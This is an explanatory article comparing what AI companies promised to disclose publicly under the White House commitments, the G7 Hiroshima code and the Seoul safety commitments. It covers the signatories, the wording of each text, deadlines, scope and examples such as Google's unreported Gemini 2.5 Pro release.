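# What AI Companies Promised to Report Publicly: The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul Commitments Compared

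## What are the three reporting promises?

An AI model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT. The company that builds a model usually knows far more than outsiders about what it can do, where it fails and what happened when testers tried to misuse it. Between July 2023 and May 2024, governments produced three texts meant to make some of this knowledge public: the White House commitments, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day). All three are voluntary, and none carries a penalty for a company that does not comply.

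### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that a group of technology companies had agreed to AI safeguards it had brokered (Associated Press, *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules*, 2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two months before the announcement, the president and vice president had called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress to them that they were responsible for the technology.

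The July document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. Most concern conduct, such as testing models before release, guarding the files that hold a trained model, and helping users recognise AI-generated images. The sixth, the main reporting promise, is to publish a report with each significant new model. The companies intended the commitments to stay in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration wrote that managing the risks of AI would require new laws and enforcement.

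Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023, when the White House named Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that trailed the leaders could have kept launching models without having to report on them. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead applies to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, which gave the promise practical effect for a firm like Cohere or Adobe. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Apple had announced its Apple Intelligence features the month before.

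Wang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen companies on their public record up to the end of 2024, see some merit in the voluntary approach. Companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. But a company may also stay out, sign and change nothing, or do part of what it promised in a way that nobody outside can verify, and the White House set up no mechanism to monitor any of this. One advantage of the informality was that the voluntary commitments remained in place when the US government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which contained binding requirements.

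### The Hiroshima code

In July 2023 the White House also said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. The code came from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under Japan's presidency that year, the G7 had started a series of talks on AI called the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October 2023 the group's leaders welcomed the code in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on organisations developing advanced AI to commit to applying it.

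The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of eleven actions, two of which concern public reporting on models and disclosure of risk policies. It has no list of signatories. The G7 describes the code as "voluntary guidance" and calls on organisations to follow it while governments develop more lasting rules. The G7 also expected that universities, civil society groups and public bodies might endorse it. The code is inconsistent about how much anyone has promised. Most of the actions are things that organisations "should" do, but in several places the wording is that organisations "commit" to something, without any organisation being named.

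If Meta or Apple releases a model covered by the White House text and publishes no report on it, a critic can say that the company broke its word. A critic can say the same about the Hiroshima code only if the company has separately declared that it follows the code.

The G7 also promised to develop ways of monitoring the code. It later turned to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which opened a questionnaire on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The organisations that have answered it are the closest thing the code has to members. The OECD lists OpenAI and Microsoft alongside the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. It cautions that recognition for taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

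### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments brokered the Seoul commitments and announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which followed an earlier AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies, nine of which had already signed the White House text. The other seven are Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu.ai from China, and xAI from the United States.

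The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework, or policy on severe risks, before the next summit in France in early 2025. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also contains a condensed version of the White House list, including public reporting on models. Companies such as xAI and Mistral, which never signed the White House commitments, therefore affirmed that practice in Seoul.

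On 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened, the British government added organisations to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to twenty. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified the new organisations as Nvidia, the California start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The OECD opened its questionnaire the same day.

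Several people quoted in the British government's announcement assumed that laws would have to follow. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Prize winner, welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that pose extreme risks, but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

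Across the White House and Seoul lists, 26 companies have signed at least one text and ten have signed both.

| Signatory of | Companies |
|---|---|
| White House and Seoul (10) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| White House only (6) | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Seoul only (10) | 01.ai, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

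The Chinese developer DeepSeek is on neither list. Its free AI app had sent Nvidia's share price down a few weeks before Nvidia signed the Seoul text. The commitments are voluntary, so they apply only to companies that join, and some important developers have not.

### Three kinds of document

Companies have responded to these instruments with documents that are easy to confuse, partly because their names overlap.

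A **model report** covers what a single model can do, its known weaknesses and the results of safety tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously or break its rules. Companies usually call it a system card or a model card and publish it when they release the model. OpenAI published an early example, the GPT-4 System Card, in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement, so at least one signatory was already doing what it later promised. More generally, Wang and colleagues point out that without better disclosure, nobody can tell whether companies changed their behaviour because of the commitments or would have done the same anyway.

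The **answers to the OECD questionnaire** cover an organisation's practices across all its models. Some questions are open-ended and others are yes-or-no. In the original version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first question is how the organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, and a later one is whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. Anthropic (2025) answered the first question in April 2025 by referring readers to the Transparency Hub on its own website, without giving a definition on the form. The OECD's site publishes these answers under the heading "Transparency Report", which is unfortunate because the White House and the G7 had used the same phrase for reports on individual models.

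A **safety framework** is a company's policy for models it may not have built yet. It describes which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which stronger safeguards or a halt become necessary. For instance, a company might write that it will not release a model able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon until safeguards reliably block such help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a real example. In the Seoul announcement, OpenAI vice president Anna Makanju cited it as a practice the company had adopted the year before. The research organisation METR keeps an index of such documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so that people can compare and criticise them.

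The three documents differ in how easily outsiders can check them. A model report mostly describes tests already done, and outsiders can sometimes repeat those tests if the model is publicly released. Questionnaire answers describe how a company works internally, which outsiders can seldom see. A safety framework describes what a company will do in future, so there is evidence of whether the company follows it only once the company builds a model close to one of its thresholds and has to decide what to do.

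### Five questions and two tests

Any duty to disclose can be analyzed by asking five questions. Annual company accounts are a familiar example, because lawmakers and accountants have had a long time to settle the answers.

1. What must the company disclose? For accounts, the answer is a standard set of statements, such as the balance sheet and the income statement.
2. To whom? A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange publishes its accounts to everyone. Other information might go only to a regulator.
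3. When? Some event has to make the disclosure due. This event is the trigger, and for accounts it is the end of the financial year. For an AI company it could be the release of a model or a date that a government has set.
4. What may the company withhold? A retailer need not print the price it pays each supplier. In the AI instruments, wording that lets a company keep back risky or commercially sensitive information is a withholding clause.
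5. Who checks? For accounts, an independent auditor does.

A duty can be strict in some respects but not others. For example, a company could have to publish a detailed report but have no deadline for doing so.

Ben Garfinkel, director of the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in the Seoul announcement that the commitments would "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". Published information can support that judgement only if it has two qualities, which company accounts illustrate.

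Disclosures are **comparable** when they answer the same question on the same terms, so that a reader can set two companies side by side. Suppose two supermarket chains publish their yearly sales. If one counts a gift card when a customer buys it and the other when somebody spends it, part of the gap between their figures comes from bookkeeping rather than from how much they sell. Accounting standards exist to remove such differences. The same problem arises when two AI companies both report that they have red-teamed a model for help with cyberattacks, but one means two days' work by its own staff and the other means two months' work by outside specialists. Brookings, a Washington think tank, assessed the first round of the OECD questionnaire and concluded that its flexible design let a wide range of organisations take part but limited comparability.

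A disclosure is **checkable** when an outsider can test it against evidence other than the company's word. The supermarket's auditor does this by checking bank statements and invoices and counting stock in the warehouse. Publishing a claim does not make it checkable. The OECD posts all answers to its questionnaire in full but says it does not review or verify them, so a reader who doubts an answer has to find evidence elsewhere.

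Neither quality guarantees the other. Two supermarkets could follow the same accounting rules and both make up their sales figures, and two honest, well-audited sets of accounts can be hard to compare if the companies followed different countries' rules.

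## What must a company disclose under each text?

The reporting duties in the three instruments are short. Those in the White House commitments take up one paragraph, plus a sentence under a different commitment. The G7's main reporting duties are in two of its eleven actions. The Seoul signatories agreed to eight numbered paragraphs that cover both actions to take and information to publish.

The White House promise is mainly about models, and the Seoul promise is mainly about company policy. The Hiroshima code covers both, in gentler language.

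### The White House list

Under commitment 6 of the White House text, companies publicly report a model's capabilities, its limitations, and the uses for which it is appropriate or inappropriate. The White House's reason was that users should understand the "known" capabilities and limitations of the systems they deal with. A company therefore has to describe what it has found, but this commitment does not require it to investigate further.

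The companies then commit to publish a report for every significant new model release within scope. The reports should include four things:

- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities, so far as it can responsibly publish them
- significant limitations in performance that affect which uses are appropriate
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
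- the results of adversarial testing (another name for red-teaming) that the company conducted to judge whether the model was fit for deployment

Most of these items are narrower than they look. If a chatbot often gets drug doses wrong, that limitation belongs in the report because it affects medical use, but the company can probably leave out that the chatbot writes dull poetry. For societal risks the companies promised only a "discussion", so a paragraph acknowledging that the model may reproduce stereotypes would arguably be enough, without measuring how often it does. The first and last items cover only tests that a company ran, so a company that never tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks has no result to report under commitment 6.

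Commitment 1 partly closes this gap. Its signatories promised to red-team all major public releases within scope and to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a system's use of tools, including its ability to control physical equipment; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. The September 2023 version, which the White House drew up for the second group of companies, adds the condition that an area be relevant to the model's capabilities and use. A reader could therefore take commitment 1 as a guide to the tests a company should run and commitment 6 as a promise to publish the findings.

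That is a sensible reading, but the text does not require companies to report a result for each of the five areas. Pistillo and Stix (2024) make a related criticism in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, that the White House text does not specify which "dangerous capabilities" a company should report. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

In Commitment 1, the companies also promise to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures in the same reports. These procedures include, for example, who the testers were, how long they had and what they were looking for, which readers need to know to judge the results.

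This sentence is easy to overlook because it comes at the end of a paragraph mostly about safety research. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the companies. Three concern red-teaming itself and seven concern commitment 6, but none is specifically about publishing procedures.

Their scoring also shows how much interpretation the wording needs. For the indicator on limitations, the researchers had to add a rule that a limitation must be specific to the model and not to AI in general. Otherwise, a company could meet the promise by copying the same warning, that language models sometimes make things up, into every report. Two of the researchers scored each company separately and disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements, about a quarter. The researchers name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement, along with differences in how much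 detail companies publish. The figure covers all eight commitments, so it does not show how ambiguous the reporting promise alone is. Commitment 6 is one of the more concrete of the eight, which also include promises such as "protecting children".

The July document also opens with a broader statement than anything in its numbered list. It states that companies have a duty to test their systems, submit them to external testing, assess biological, cybersecurity and societal risks, and make the results public, with no qualifications about responsible disclosure or significant limitations. But this passage sets out principles, and the companies' own promises, which come afterwards, are more carefully worded. The September document starts directly with the list. A critic could, with some justification, quote the broad statement to July signatories such as Google or Meta, but would have a weaker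 case against September signatories such as Adobe or Salesforce.

Outside these reports, the signatories promised to do many things without promising to tell the public about them. For instance, they committed to set up programmes to detect insiders who might steal a model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have such a programme but not publish evidence of it.

### The Hiroshima version

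The G7 published its code three months after the first White House announcement, and action 3 closely follows commitment 6. The heading covers the same capabilities, limitations and uses, and action 3 repeats the phrase about limitations that affect appropriate use word for word. As in the White House text, organisations should publish a report for each significant new release. The code then lists four items.

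The G7 widened several of them. The evaluations should cover security risks and risks to human rights as well as safety and societal risks. The passage on social effects also covers discrimination and threats to privacy or personal data. The G7 wants "discussion and assessment" of these effects, which suggests a company should judge how serious they are. Red-teaming results should come from tests of whether a model was ready to move beyond the development stage, a decision that may come before public release.

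The G7 also weakened the whole list by introducing it with the words "should include, for example". This makes it difficult to accuse an organisation of breaking its commitment if it publishes a report without any red-teaming results. The reports are to contain "meaningful information", but the code does not define "meaningful".

Under action 3, the information should also be clear enough for users, and for businesses that build products on a model, to interpret the model's output and use it appropriately. The White House text has no equivalent provision. A 150-page report with scores on dozens of technical tests might include everything on the White House list and still fall short of action 3 if it never explained which tasks a hospital should not use the model for.

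Under Action 5, organisations should develop, carry out and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management. These include processes for identifying, assessing, preventing and addressing risks, and for making someone accountable for that work. Where appropriate, organisations should also disclose privacy policies that cover personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs.

A company could meet most of action 5 with fairly ordinary corporate documents. It could describe its risk committee, explain that the committee reviews each product before launch, and publish a privacy notice. The G7 did not ask companies to state which risks would be unacceptable or what would make them stop, so the company would not have to say how dangerous a model must be for the committee to reject it.

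Under action 4, on sharing information about risks and incidents, organisations should also report relevant information to the public. The action does not list what they should report, so it adds little to action 3.

### The Seoul safety framework

The Seoul signatories promised to show that they develop AI responsibly by publishing a safety framework on severe risks, such as the risk that a future model could help criminals shut down an electricity grid. The numbered paragraphs of the commitments, as reproduced by AGORA, set out what the framework must contain.

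Under paragraph II, the company sets a threshold at which a model's risk would be intolerable without added safeguards. The threshold might be the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a grid operator's software without expert help. The company should explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. It should also take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate.

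Under paragraph III, the company describes how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep the risk below the threshold. The text mentions changes to the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse requests for attack code, and security controls to prevent theft of an unreleased model. Under paragraph IV, the company sets out the process it would follow if the model reached the threshold anyway. It continues development or deployment only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

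A Seoul framework is more demanding than the policies in action 5 of the Hiroshima code, because a company has to name a limit in advance. The signatories also accepted that their approaches might change as the science develops, and promised to announce and explain such changes publicly. For example, a company that raises its threshold for cyberattacks should say so and give its reasons.

The Seoul text, however, has no list of severe risks. The White House and the G7 both named areas for testing, including weapons and cyberattacks, whereas each Seoul signatory decides what its framework will cover. A company could be criticized for a framework that covered biological weapons but left out the electricity grid, but the framework would not violate the text.

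A footnote also lets companies choose whether to define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. One company could therefore comply by writing that it will act when a model can carry out a certain attack, and another by writing that it will act when it estimates the yearly chance of a major blackout at more than one in ten thousand. The footnote also says it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, which rules out, at least in principle, a threshold such as "unacceptable levels of harm". This is the most precise quality standard in the three texts.

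Paragraph VII commits signatories to disclose more than the framework itself. They will provide public transparency on how they implement paragraphs I to VI, though a clause lets them withhold some information. The commitments in those paragraphs include assessing the risks of actual models, checking how close those models are to the thresholds, investing in better methods, and assigning staff and resources to the work.

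How much paragraph VII requires depends on what "implementation" means. On a narrow reading, a company complies by publishing a policy and occasionally describing how it operates. On a broader reading, the company must also publish what happened when it applied the policy to a particular model, including how close the model came to each threshold. The word "implementation" favours the broader reading, since one implements a policy by applying it. But the heading above paragraph VII supports the narrow reading, because it refers to transparency about companies' "approaches", and the UK government also used that word when it summarised the agreement for the press.

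Pistillo and Stix conclude that the signatories need to define "public transparency" in more detail. Their own proposals do not define it, because they concern confidential sharing with government institutes before a model's release.

Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and whether the company follows it. The wording is "how, if at all", so a company can comply by stating that no outsiders are involved. Someone deciding whether to trust the framework could still learn from that answer that nobody independent had examined it.

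A document written for Seoul can also serve for Hiroshima. Anthropic's web page *Voluntary Commitments* links the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to both the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. Wang and colleagues praise the page for showing which of the company's actions correspond to which promises, but note that the company judged the matches itself. A general governance policy written for the G7 would be harder to present as a Seoul framework, because it would probably contain no thresholds.

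### Seoul's second promise

Each Seoul signatory committed to publish a framework. It also affirmed its commitment to report publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, because the Seoul preamble repeats the White House list in condensed form.

The preamble condenses the list and omits almost all the detail, keeping only the first part of the heading of commitment 6. On public reporting, it does not mention safety evaluations, societal effects or red-teaming results. It also does not promise to publish red-teaming procedures or refer to a report for each significant release.

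The condensed Seoul wording makes little difference for the ten companies that signed both texts, because the fuller White House wording also applies to them. The other ten Seoul signatories have only the condensed version. If OpenAI publishes a model report without any safety evaluations, critics can cite the item in the White House text that it ignored. If Mistral AI or Zhipu.ai does the same, critics can cite only its promise to report capabilities and limitations, which a launch announcement with a few test scores and a warning about errors might satisfy.

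A definition at the end of the Seoul text narrows the duty further by limiting the commitments to "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose models are much less capable than the leading ones still promised to publish a safety framework, but it could argue that none of its current models requires a report. That argument would be easier for a smaller developer such as Naver than for Google.

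### The contents side by side

The table lists each item, whether it concerns a particular model or the company as a whole, and the verb the text uses for it. The numbers refer to the commitment, action or paragraph that contains the item, and a dash means the text does not name the item.

| What to disclose | About | White House | Hiroshima | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses | Model | commit (6) | call on (3) | affirm (preamble) |
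| Effects on society, such as bias | Model | commit (6) | should, for example (3) | – |
| Effects on human rights and privacy | Model | – | should, for example (3) | – |
| Safety evaluations | Model | should (6) | should, for example (3) | – |
| Results of red-teaming | Model | should (6) | should, for example (3) | – |
| Red-teaming and safety procedures | Company | commit (1) | – | – |
| Governance and risk management | Company | – | expected to (5) | will (VI, VII) |
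| Privacy policies | Company | – | should, where appropriate (5) | – |
| Measures to reduce risk | Company | – | should (5) | will (III) |
| Thresholds for severe risks | Company | – | – | will (II) |
| Reasons for the thresholds, with examples | Company | – | – | should (II) |
| Steps to take if a model reaches a threshold | Company | – | – | will (IV) |
| How the company has put its promises into practice | Both | – | – | will (VII) |
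| Part that outsiders play | Both | – | – | will (VIII) |

Some entries in the table are debatable. On the broader reading of paragraph VII, a Seoul signatory would have to publish at least a summary of its safety evaluations, because its commitments include evaluating models. The red-teaming procedures in commitment 1 concern how a company works, but they belong in a report about a model and may well differ from one model to the next.

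The White House and Seoul texts overlap very little. A company that published excellent model reports but no safety framework would keep its White House promises and neglect much of what it promised in Seoul. The reverse would be true of a company that published a detailed framework but little about its models. The Hiroshima code touches on both subjects but doesn't mention thresholds.

### Commit, should, will and call on

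The verbs in the three texts affect what the public can fairly hold a company to, even though the texts are voluntary and no court will have to decide what the verbs mean.

In the White House text, companies "commit to publish" the reports and "commit" to disclose their procedures. The wording on the reports' contents is weaker, because they "should include" the four items. Two of those items, limitations and societal effects, also appear in the heading of commitment 6, which gives them the force of a commitment. The other two, safety evaluations and red-teaming results, are covered only by "should". These two contain the test evidence that outsiders would most like to check.

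The companies agreed to a text saying that the reports "should" include test results. It is reasonable to read this as a commitment to include them, since someone who says "I commit to send you a report, and it should include the accounts" would not normally feel free to leave the accounts out. A company that omitted its safety evaluations without explanation would have gone against what it signed. But technical standards usually use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, and a company's lawyers would know the difference.

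In the G7 code, governments mostly state what they want from organisations. They "call on" organisations to follow the code and set out what they "should" or "are encouraged to" do. The code occasionally uses "commit" in passages on subjects such as testing and safety research, but not in action 3 or action 5. The strongest language on disclosure is in action 5, which says organisations "are expected to" disclose their governance policies. Even an organisation that publicly endorses the code has considerable room to decide what it has promised.

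The Seoul text is the firmest of the three about what a company's published document must contain. The signatories "undertake" to demonstrate responsible development by publishing a framework, and they "will" set out thresholds, describe safeguards and explain what role outsiders play. A framework without any threshold would break the promise. The drafters used "should" for the reasons and examples that accompany a threshold, so a company that left those out would be in much the same position as a White House signatory that left out its red-teaming results. The promise about model reports is vaguer, since the signatories only "affirm their commitment to implement" existing best practices.

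### What the drafters left open

None of the three texts prescribes headings, tables, order or format for company disclosures. The White House's four items come closest to a template, but a company may combine them or spread them over several documents.

The texts also set no units of measurement. A company could report red-teaming results as the share of attacks that succeeded, a grade from low to critical, or a sentence of prose. It could report the testing effort in hours, in number of testers, or not at all. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in six government policies from the G7, Canada, the European Union and the United States. Those policies do not specify how precisely companies must report numbers, and they set no standards for reporting evaluations.

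A company that reports an exam score under White House commitment 6 or Hiroshima action 3 does not have to explain how it got the score. This can make comparisons between models misleading. When Google introduced Gemini, it compared the model's score on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, directly with GPT-4's. Google had used a more elaborate prompting method for Gemini, including step-by-step reasoning, than the one behind GPT-4's score, so part of the difference could come from the method. Researchers have also found that running the same exam with different software can noticeably change the scores, and sometimes the ranking of the models.

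The White House text also sets no minimum level of detail. Wang and colleagues ask how much internal or external red-teaming the White House wanted, which the text doesn't specify. Suppose a report contained the sentence "Outside experts tested the model for dangerous capabilities and we judged the remaining risk acceptable." It mentions a safety evaluation and gives a result of sorts. Most readers would consider it inadequate, but it is hard to show from the wording of commitment 6 alone that it falls short.

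Bommasani and colleagues also tried to measure how much the policies cover. They took a list of 100 things a developer could disclose from an index some of them had created the year before, and counted how many each policy required.

| Policy | How the company built the model | The model itself | Its use and effects | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
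| Hiroshima code | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| EU AI Act | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US bill on model transparency | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |

The zeros mean that neither voluntary text requires a company to publish anything about its training data, the people it paid to prepare the data, or the computing power it used. The Seoul commitments, which came after the paper, do not mention these subjects either. Copyright holders, for example, could not learn from any of the three instruments whether a company had trained a model on their work.

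The totals deserve some caution because one person did the matching for each policy, and the researchers admit that broad promises are hard to match to narrow items. The list of 100 also reflects their own view of what companies should disclose. A reader concerned mainly with catastrophic risks might not mind that the White House text had nothing on wages or carbon emissions, and would give dangerous capabilities more weight than a count of items does. Bommasani and Klyman also worked with Wang on the later study of the White House commitments, so the two papers' complaints about vague wording are not independent.

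One argument for the loose drafting is that in 2023 and 2024 nobody had reliable tests for many of the dangers that governments feared. The White House text describes safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the Seoul signatories referred to the evolving state of the science. If governments had fixed a set of tests in July 2023, companies might have kept reporting results from them long after researchers had found better ones. A detailed form might also have discouraged some companies from signing.

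These are good reasons for not prescribing particular tests, but they do not explain why there is no template. A government could ask every company which dangers it tested for, who did the testing, how long it took and what they found, and leave the choice of tests to the company. Bommasani and colleagues propose a similar common list of fields, in which a company that does not want to answer leaves the entry visible and, where possible, gives its reasons. Readers could then distinguish a test that a company never ran from a result that it withheld. Wang and colleagues suggest that governments could keep a short public version of the commitments and put the details, including what counts as sufficient evidence, in an appendix.

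Social media reporting provides some evidence that companies give specific answers when asked specific questions. For years, social media companies decided what to include in their content moderation reports, and the reports were hard to compare. The European Union's Digital Services Act then made such reporting compulsory for large platforms, and the 19 that reported in the first round included information on their moderation staff by language. X, formerly Twitter, reported more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English and at most two for each of several other languages, including Dutch, Polish and Hebrew.

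## Who must receive the information, when, and what may be withheld?

A company could cover every item on the White House list and still leave most outsiders uninformed, for instance by publishing its report a year after releasing the model. The commitments address who must receive the information, when, and what may be withheld in a few short phrases. In spring 2025 Google and OpenAI each released a prominent model without a report, and each based its defense on one of those phrases.

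### The intended readers

In commitment 6 of the White House text, companies promise to report to the public, chiefly for the benefit of users. One document therefore has to serve very different readers. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024), a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, points out that regulators, independent researchers and businesses building on a model read documentation for different purposes and with different levels of expertise. For example, plain advice on when to trust a chatbot's medical answers would help a patient but be of little use to a security researcher.

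Commitment 6 does not single out governments as recipients. In commitment 2, companies promise to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The one concrete step they promise is to set up or join a forum for this purpose. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the White House announcement.

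Wang and colleagues credited all sixteen signatories with joining a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test AI models. They credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the government, because those two companies had signed agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. The researchers counted only non-public information and found no evidence that companies passed any to the government through the consortium.

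The Hiroshima code lists both deployers (businesses that use a model in their own products or services) and users as recipients. Under action 4, organisations should also share information such as evaluation reports with industry, governments, civil society and academia, and with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". The G7 did not say which authorities are relevant, so a company that operates in all seven countries could justify sending its evaluation reports to all seven governments or to none.

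Signatories to the Seoul text owe the public an account of how they carry out their commitments. They should also share more detailed information that cannot be made public with "trusted actors", including their home government, which a footnote defines as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. The British government helped to broker the text but is not the home government of any of the twenty signatories, because none has its headquarters in the United Kingdom.

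The Seoul text does not limit trusted actors to home governments, so Britain can be one. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google said it did so only after releasing the model to the public on 25 March 2025, according to a TIME report quoted in the forum post *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. The Seoul text sets no date for sharing with trusted actors, so Google could give access after release without breaking its wording.

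### When a disclosure is due

In the White House commitments, companies promised reports for all significant new models within scope that they release to the public. The G7's Hiroshima code also ties reports to releases, but it leaves out the word "public". A company that offers a model only to a few selected banks has therefore arguably made a release under the code, but not a public release under the White House text. The code also says that reports should be kept up to date, so an organisation that retrains a model after launch should revise its report.

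Neither the White House nor the Hiroshima text defines a "significant" release or says how soon afterwards the report is due. Both ask for reports "for" new releases, which could mean on the day, within a month or at any later time. The natural reading is that users should have the report when they start using the model, since the White House wanted them to understand the model's limitations. But a company that publishes late can say it never agreed to a deadline.

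The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much room this leaves companies. According to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, anyone could use the model for free from the day it came out. Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". The White House text has no exception for experimental releases, and it is hard to argue that a model open to everyone is not public. Google had also claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", as Fortune (2025) reported, which made it difficult to argue that the release was insignificant.

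In August 2025, British lawmakers wrote to Google accusing it of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitment, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). TIME reported that the letter also asked Google to set a specific timeline for publishing safety reports on future models. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

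On the wording alone, the lawmakers would have had a stronger case about lateness under the White House text. The Seoul promise to report on a model's capabilities and limitations has no trigger, such as a release, so it is hard to say when a signatory is late. The lawmakers asked for a timeline, in effect requesting the deadline that the drafters had left out.

The Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, the only fixed date in the three instruments. The original signatories had almost nine months to publish theirs before the summit in France. Read literally, the text gave the four companies that joined in February 2025 only three days, and the British government's page sets no separate date for them.

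Signatories must also explain later changes to their approach, but the text does not say whether they should do so before the changes take effect. A company could relax a threshold in March, release a model under the looser rule in June and explain both in November. That would defeat the purpose of the explanation, because outsiders could object only after the model was released.

The promise in paragraph VII to be open about how the company is carrying out its commitments has no date either. Under paragraph I, companies should assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, but the paragraph does not specify when they should publish the assessments. Howell and Ifayemi therefore group the Seoul text with frameworks that do not specify at what stage of a model's life a company should produce its documents, though they could sort most of the Hiroshima requirements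 by stage.

No instrument requires a company to report at regular intervals. The OECD questionnaire has yearly updates, but the code behind it does not require them. Companies' financial accounts are due every year, so a missing set is obvious. Under the AI instruments, a company that releases no significant model and does not change its framework need not publish anything new, however much its testing or staffing has changed. As a modest remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they did about each one.

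### Which models count

A trigger matters only for models within scope, and the scope is the hardest part of the White House text to interpret. The July 2023 version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave the example of models more powerful than any already released, and listed GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 among those released models.

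The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, every later model that beats GPT-4 and the others as they stood that summer is in scope. If it refers to the date of each new release, only a model that beats everything else on the market needs a report.

The named models favour the fixed reading, since there was little reason to name them if they would soon be irrelevant. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) also took the scope to mean the next generation of models, those more powerful than any released at the time. But the named models are only examples, and the industry usually uses "frontier" for the most advanced models at any given time.

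The gap between the two readings grows each year, because the fixed one covers more models as ordinary ones overtake GPT-4. The moving one can cover only a single company. If two developers release flagship models a week apart and the second model is slightly weaker, its developer owes no report.

For the companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so rivals' models no longer count. "Current" is still ambiguous, but the drafters dropped the list of named models, and the most natural reading seems to be that a new model is compared with the company's best at the time of release.

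None of this wording specifies how to measure power. If a model is the best at writing code but mediocre at mathematics, whether it is "overall" more powerful is a matter of opinion, usually the company's.

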